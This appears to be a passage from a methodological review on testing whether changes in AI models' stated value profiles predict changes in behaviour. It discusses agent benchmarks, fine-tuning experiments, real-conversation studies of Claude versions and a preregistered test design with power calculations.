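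This is the right kind of test, but the conditions made success more likely. Tim used models whose rankings had predicted held-out choices well, and pairs of values on which those rankings differed greatly. Two successive versions from one developer may differ much less than Grok-4 and GPT-4.1-mini do.

Tim also took requests that models sometimes refuse and rewrote them to appeal to a model's highly ranked values. The note reports that this generally made no difference to refusals. Trained rules may decide such cases regardless of a model's other priorities, so requests near the boundary of refusal are poor tasks for detecting a shift in values.

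### Agents and the software around them

A model's behaviour increasingly includes actions as well as text. An agent is a model that works through a harness, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) built *Agent-ValueBench*, a set of 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments, and ran 14 models on it. Each task puts two values in conflict without naming them, and scoring guides describe the actions that would serve each value. Psychologists checked the tasks and guides, and a language model scored the full record of what the agent did.

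The same model produced a different value profile when given the same items as multiple-choice questions. In the tasks based on the PVQ-40 values, the agents scored highest on security, self-direction and universalism. Benevolence was among the three lowest, although models usually rate it highly on the questionnaire.

The harness also affected the results. Conformity ranked seventh for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a simple harness called ReAct and second in another called OpenClaw. Switching from ReAct to OpenClaw raised the conformity score by 2.62 points for Sonnet 4.6 but only 0.58 for Kimi K2.5, so the difference between the two models changed by about two points. Some of this may be noise, because the study seems to have run each model only about once per task, judging by its total of just over 60,000 runs. Even so, a comparison of two versions needs to use the same harness, and a difference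 found in one harness may not appear in another.

### Changing the ratings by training

Profiles and behaviour might change together across many versions because something else affects both. Larger models, for example, might rate tradition lower and also give less traditional advice. An experiment can rule this out by deliberately changing a model's ratings and comparing its behaviour with that of a suitable control.

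Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (first published as *Survey-to-Behavior*). They had three open models rate 594 statements about the ten values. For each value, they then fine-tuned a copy of each model to give that value's statements the lowest rating, 1, and to keep its usual ratings for the other statements. They trained a control copy in the same way with no ratings changed. On statements outside the training data, the average rating of the targeted value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, while ratings of the other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6.

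The researchers then gave the models 2,902 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o had labelled each post with a central value, the verdict to expect from somebody who cares a lot about that value, and the verdict to expect from somebody who cares little. Two people checked 290 of the posts and found the labels mostly reasonable, with average ratings of 4.1 for the value and 4.4 for the verdicts on a five-point scale. The outcome was a probability gain, calculated from the differences between the trained copy and the control:

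Gain = change in the low-commitment verdict − change in the high-commitment verdict + 0.5 × change in the remaining verdict

The table shows how far the ratings fell for four of the values, followed by the gain in percentage points. A positive gain means the verdicts moved as expected.

| Value | Posts | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 500 | 2.76, +10.6 | 3.07, +12.4 | 2.99, +60.7 |
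| Self-direction | 500 | 1.84, +12.5 | 2.37, +25.6 | 2.96, +8.7 |
| Conformity | 500 | 2.32, −3.6 | 1.88, −2.4 | 3.13, −3.0 |
| Tradition | 31 | 2.13, −4.6 | 2.65, −3.6 | 1.68, −1.4 |

Both copies were trained on the same statements, so the altered ratings probably caused the difference between them. This is evidence that training a model to answer a questionnaire differently can change its judgments elsewhere, which a correlation between public releases could not establish. But a release that answers differently will not necessarily behave differently. Training on other material may change the answers without changing the behaviour, or the reverse.

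The size of the fall in ratings also did not reliably predict the effect on verdicts. Qwen's ratings fell slightly further for conformity than for security, yet its verdicts moved strongly in the expected direction only for security. Nie and colleagues attribute part of the problem to wording. About three quarters of the conformity statements contained words such as "follow", "obey" or "rules". After they rewrote the statements to describe active behaviour, the gain for conformity became positive in all three models but was only 2 to 4 points. Rewriting the statements for self-direction, benevolence and universalism in the opposite way reduced their gains.

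The tables report each copy's gain only on posts about the value it was trained on. If training on low ratings for security made Qwen more willing to blame people in general, its verdicts would move in the expected direction on every post where blame was the low-security verdict. Testing the same copy on posts about other values would show whether the change was specific to security.

The researchers also tested two of the values in text-based games whose instructions were to complete achievements and earn points. Training to reduce achievement lowered all three models' game scores. Training to reduce power raised one model's score and lowered the other two. The questionnaire statements about power concerned things such as wealth, authority and recognition, which had little to do with scoring points. A task tests a value fairly only if the value gives the model a reason to choose differently.

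### Two Claude versions in real conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examines real conversations, which avoid the artificiality of a test. The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label the values in conversations on Anthropic's website, without letting people read them. It also labelled how Claude responded to the user's own values, from strong support to strong resistance. An appendix compares Claude 3 Opus with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both overall and for two common kinds of task.

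| Conversations | Strong support: 3 Opus, 3.7 Sonnet | Strong resistance: 3 Opus, 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 43.8%, 28.4% | 9.5%, 2.1% |
| Creative writing | 58.7%, 37.2% | 7.9%, 10.5% |
| Software development | 10.2%, 15.6% | 0.0%, 0.3% |

Overall, Opus resisted users' values more than four times as often as 3.7 Sonnet did, but in creative writing and software development it resisted them slightly less often. Users brought different work to the two versions. The two most common tasks for Opus were writing academic papers, at 17.2%, and creative writing, at 15.3%. Much of the overall difference could therefore come from what people asked for, rather than from the newer model having become more compliant.

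Huang, Durmus and colleagues conclude that Opus remains more "values-laden" when the task is held constant. Its higher rate of strong support in creative writing fits this conclusion, but its lower rate in software development does not. The tasks are also only loosely matched, because "creative writing" covers many kinds of request, and people who chose the older Opus model may have asked for different stories from those who used 3.7 Sonnet. The two models also belong to different product lines, so they differ in more than generation.

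The labels cannot replace a Schwartz profile. The study found 3,307 values, including "helpfulness", "clarity" and "technical excellence", which describe good work more than competing life goals. The researchers think that each of Schwartz's values has an equivalent in their list, but they did not score the two versions on Schwartz's values. Counting how often a value appears also does not show which value the model prioritised when two conflicted. An analyst could find realistic conflicts in conversations like these, then give both versions the same requests.

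### A test with the predictions fixed beforehand

The following procedure tests a profile shift by predicting where the new version will behave differently:

1. Calculate how the stated gap between each pair of values changed. Check first that the change exceeds the questionnaire's noise floor.
2. Write tasks in which two values favour different outcomes. The model should have to produce something, such as a plan or a budget, without rating anything or naming a value. Ask people who don't know the prediction which outcome serves which value.
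3. Try the tasks on the old version and drop those that always end the same way. Discard these trial results, because tasks chosen for an unusually even split in a few runs will tend to look less even in the next ones, whichever version runs them.
4. Record the predictions, the scoring rules and the treatment of refusals in a dated public file. Include some pairs of values whose stated gap did not change.
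5. Run both versions in the same period, with the same system prompt, tools and harness, in conversations that do not contain the questionnaire.
6. Remove the version names, shuffle the outputs and have people or a fixed scoring model judge which side each output favoured.
7. Compare the change with the differences between repeated tests of the old version on the same tasks.

The analyst also needs to check that the tasks can detect a shift. To do this, the analyst can run the old version again with a system prompt that tells it to give little weight to custom. If its outputs still favour custom as often as before, the tasks are not sensitive enough, and finding no difference between versions would be only weak evidence that behaviour has stayed the same.

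Fixing the predictions in advance matters because ten values form 45 pairs, and an analyst who looked at all the results first could almost always find a few pairs that changed in the right direction. With results for every pair, a better summary is whether larger changes in the stated gap go with larger changes in behaviour. The 45 gaps all come from ten scores, though, so they provide much less evidence than 45 independent predictions would.

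### Working through a fall in tradition

In the value-conflicts study by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, the published score for tradition fell by 0.47 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6. Other scores fell too, so GPT-5.6 won't necessarily favour tradition less in every conflict. The table shows how much the gap between tradition and four other values changed, with a possible task for each.

| Task | Outcome that serves tradition | Competing outcome | Change in the stated gap |
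|---|---|---|---|
| Write a family's schedule for a religious holiday when a relative needs help moving house | Everyone attends the ceremony | Some people miss it to help (benevolence) | −0.48 |
| Divide a town's festival budget | Most goes to the yearly procession | Most goes to a new event (stimulation) | −0.37 |
| Plan a wedding when the families expect a customary ceremony | The plan follows the custom | The couple design their own ceremony (self-direction) | −0.22 |
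| Write a training plan for an athlete whose sessions clash with a weekly religious observance | The observance stays free | Training takes its place (achievement) | −0.06 |

The clearest prediction is that GPT-5.6 will more often favour benevolence over tradition by letting some relatives miss the ceremony to help with the move. It should also shift money towards the new event. The predicted change is smaller for the wedding, which sets tradition against self-direction, even though self-direction might seem the most obvious opposite of tradition. The athlete's plan should hardly change, because achievement fell nearly as far as tradition did. If GPT-5.6 drops religious observances as readily for training as for helping a relative, it may have become less accommodating to religion in general, and the changed balance between tradition and benevolence would not explain the result.

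The evidence for these predictions is weak. If each score again has an independent standard error of 0.10, the change for benevolence is 2.4 standard errors from zero, which would not be significant after correcting for the comparison of tradition with nine other values. The analyst should collect a new profile of both versions before writing the tasks. The experiment by Nie and colleagues is another reason for caution, because the verdicts did not move as expected even though the models' ratings for tradition fell by 1.7 to 2.7 points, several times the fall in GPT-5.6. The experiment had only 31 posts about tradition, but the reported p-values imply that the gain was probably no more than about 2 points for Falcon and 6 for the other two models. A small effect is still possible, but one as large as the effect for security is unlikely.

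The test must therefore be large enough to detect a modest change. Suppose the analyst writes 60 tasks that set tradition against benevolence and runs both versions 20 times on each. For every task, the analyst subtracts the old version's share of traditional outcomes from the new version's. If these differences have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, their average has a standard error of 25/√60, or 3.2 points. A fall of 10 points would then be easy to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 5 points with a one-sided 5% test, the analyst would need about 155 tasks. Running the same 60 tasks more often would help much less than adding new ones.

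If traditional outcomes fell by more than the noise floor, and the fall was larger for benevolence than for achievement, this would support the claim that GPT-5.6 gives tradition less weight in tasks like these. If they stayed the same even though the system prompt check had moved them, the lower score would probably be specific to the dilemmas that produced it. If they rose, this would count against the prediction, and the analyst should not explain it away by relabelling the tasks.

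One correct prediction would be weak evidence that profile shifts predict behaviour in general, so the analyst needs several pairs of versions, each with its own prediction. If every prediction had an even chance of being right, five out of five would be correct by luck about 3% of the time. Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max would be a better pair to begin with than the two GPT versions, because the Qwen profiles clearly differ by more than noise. The stated gaps between tradition and each of conformity, security and achievement changed by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 points.
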